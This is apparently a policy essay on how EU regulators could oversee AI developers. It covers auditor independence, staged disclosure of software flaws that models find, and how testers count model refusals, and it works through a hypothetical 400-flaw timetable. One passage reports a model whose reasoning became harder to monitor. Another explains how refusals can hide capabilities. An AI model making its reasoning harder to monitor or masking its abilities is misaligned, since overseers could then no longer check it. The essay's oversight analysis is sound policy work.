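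Private auditors have a different conflict of interest, because the company they audit usually pays them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. A regulator that relies on a private auditor to check an AI developer should therefore choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, and forbid the auditor to sell the developer other services. The developer should be able to remove attack details from the auditor's report, but not unwelcome conclusions.

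Developers and the EU are both moving towards outside checks. Martino Lena writes that a few days after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to working with embedded third-party evaluators. The European Commission promises an EU evaluation capacity, expected to start work in 2027, to strengthen third-party assessment and support the AI Office (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI will also help the AI Office with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*).

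### Waiting until the flaws are fixed

A developer can tell a regulator now that a flaw exists and share the details once users have fixed it. Until then, the regulator has only the developer's word. When the details arrive, the regulator can check them against a hash included in the first notice, as readers will be able to do with Anthropic's April findings. This check comes too late for urgent decisions, but over time it shows whether a developer's early warnings are reliable.

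Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. Since July 2025, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline about a week after each report, without the technical details. An AI developer could send regulators the same kind of notice.

EU law now requires staged reports about some flaws. Since 11 September, the Cyber Resilience Act has made manufacturers report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the timetable:

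- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
- general information and a first assessment within 72 hours;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure is available.

The manufacturer sends each report once, through a shared platform. The report goes to the computer emergency team in the manufacturer's country, to ENISA, and normally to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available.

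The first team can delay passing a report on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions, which include the sensitivity of the information. The delay can also apply to a single country's team, according to Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 4 Terms and conditions for applying cybersecurity-related grounds* (2026). In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack, and that someone has invoked security grounds for the delay. This is a useful model for AI developers because an authority can learn about a problem without learning how to exploit it.

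But the Act's duty falls on the product's manufacturer and begins when attackers are already using the flaw. An AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's browser has no such duty, and often no attacker knows about the flaw yet. Telling many governments is then riskier, because a leak could start the attacks. Dozens of security experts objected even to the rule for exploited flaws, warning in an October 2023 open letter that governments would build up a collection of unrepaired flaws that spies might use and hackers might steal.

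Delaying disclosure also has risks. Some makers never release a patch. Even after one comes out, the details should stay secret for a while, because attackers study patches and many users install them late. If a developer alone decides when disclosure is safe, it may find reasons to keep an embarrassing result secret for years. A deadline that it can extend only by explaining why would prevent this.

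### Publishing safety judgements in a common format

Regulators could also check more from public documents if developers reported their decisions in the same way. Martino Lena proposes a public list of judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after its launch. The AI Office would maintain the list without prescribing the answers, and developers would state what they decided for each judgement and on what principle.

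One of her examples is a model refusing to do a dangerous task during a test. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task if it hadn't refused. This can overstate a model's abilities, but it prevents refusals from hiding them.

How testers count refusals can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 25 and fails 15. Its score is 85% if refusals count as successes, 60% if they count as failures and 80% if the testers leave them out. A central bank comparing two developers' models could easily mistake a difference in counting for a difference in danger. A line on a common form stating how the testers counted refusals would prevent this without helping an attacker.

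In another example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could inform that decision, but someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. If the AI Office compared several developers' answers, it could see which company accepts risks that the others reject, and ask why.

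A common format would help inspectors and auditors see where to look, and it takes little work, so it is worth adding to the Code of Practice when the Commission next revises it. It would not show whether the answers are true, and developers could fill it with vague phrases, as some do in their safety policies.

### An illustration: one model, 400 flaws

In a hypothetical case, an American developer testing an unreleased model finds 400 serious flaws in 60 widely used programs, including some that banks depend on. Its staff confirm the findings on day 1, and it plans to launch the model in the EU on day 60. There is no sign that attackers know about any of the flaws.

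The makers of the 60 programs get the most information. On day 1, each receives a full report on its product, including proof that the attack works, because only the maker can fix the product. The table shows what the authorities could receive.

| Recipient | Day 1 | Day 30 | After fixes are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Summary, and use of the model by its testing institute | Test methods, and names of products whose makers have not responded | Technical reports on the repaired flaws |
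| AI Office | Summary, planned launch date and a hash of each flaw report | Supervised reading of test methods, and restricted testing | A random sample of reports to check against the hashes |
| Bank supervisor | Broad kinds of software affected, and the likely number of repairs | Revised timetable, and any product that banks should isolate | List of repaired products, with severity |
| ENISA | Summary and a contact at the developer | Names of products whose makers have not responded, with workarounds | Technical reports that help defenders detect attacks |
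| FSB | Nothing | A summary fit for publication | Public lessons for financial firms |

The home government gets use of the model early because its institute can check the developer's claims and its security agencies can help protect the model from theft. It does not get the list of unrepaired flaws because its intelligence agencies might want to keep them secret for their own use. An institute with the model could still find many of the same flaws itself, so withholding the list provides less protection than it appears to. The developer could ask the institute to agree in writing to report any flaws it finds to the software's maker.

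The AI Office has to judge the developer's testing, so it needs the methods but not the names of vulnerable products. Starting on day 30 gives the Office a month before the launch. The Office would also receive the Model Report by day 60 if the developer has signed the Code of Practice.

The bank supervisor can use the early summary to tell banks to free up staff for a large number of repairs. The supervisor gets a product's name on day 30 only if no repair is expected soon and banks can do something useful, such as disconnecting the product from the internet. ENISA also gets names because it can act on them, by pressing makers that have ignored the developer's emails and helping national teams find a workaround.

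Whatever the FSB learns reaches 24 jurisdictions, so it gets a summary only once the software makers have had a month's head start.

"After fixes are released" should mean after each flaw's own fix is released and users have had time to install it, not after the last fix. Suppose there are 400 flaws and makers repair half of the remaining ones every 30 days. They would fix the first 200 by day 30 but take about 260 days to get down to the last one. If users need 30 days to install a repair, the developer could share details of the first 200 flaws by about day 60. Waiting for all 400 would keep harmless details from defenders for months.

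The timetable should change if attackers start using one of the flaws. If the product is sold in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act would then give its maker 24 hours from learning of the attacks to send an early warning. The developer should immediately give ENISA and the bank supervisor the product's name and any workaround, because secrecy no longer protects users from attackers who already know about the flaw.

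Several of these choices are open to dispute. American officials would probably expect the full list on day 1 and could argue that they need it to protect power stations and hospitals. Someone who trusts the civilian agencies to keep the list from the intelligence services might agree. The AI Office might also want to start testing on day 1, but the developer may have no legal duty to allow this before the launch.

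Making the FSB wait is also debatable. If a summary is safe to publish on day 30, it may be nearly as safe on day 1, and the delay leaves poorer countries less time to prepare. The argument for waiting is that news of the model would prompt attackers to search the same kinds of software before makers had started repairs. A week might be enough time for makers to start. Whether to name an unrepaired product to ENISA and a bank supervisor is harder to decide, and depends on whether a workaround exists. If banks can neither isolate the product nor do without it, knowing its name would help them little, and a leak could do a lot of harm.

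A Chinese developer could not lawfully follow the same schedule. China's 2021 rules on software flaws forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The developer could tell a German company about a flaw in the company's software but could not give ENISA the details on day 30, so ENISA would have to get them from the company.
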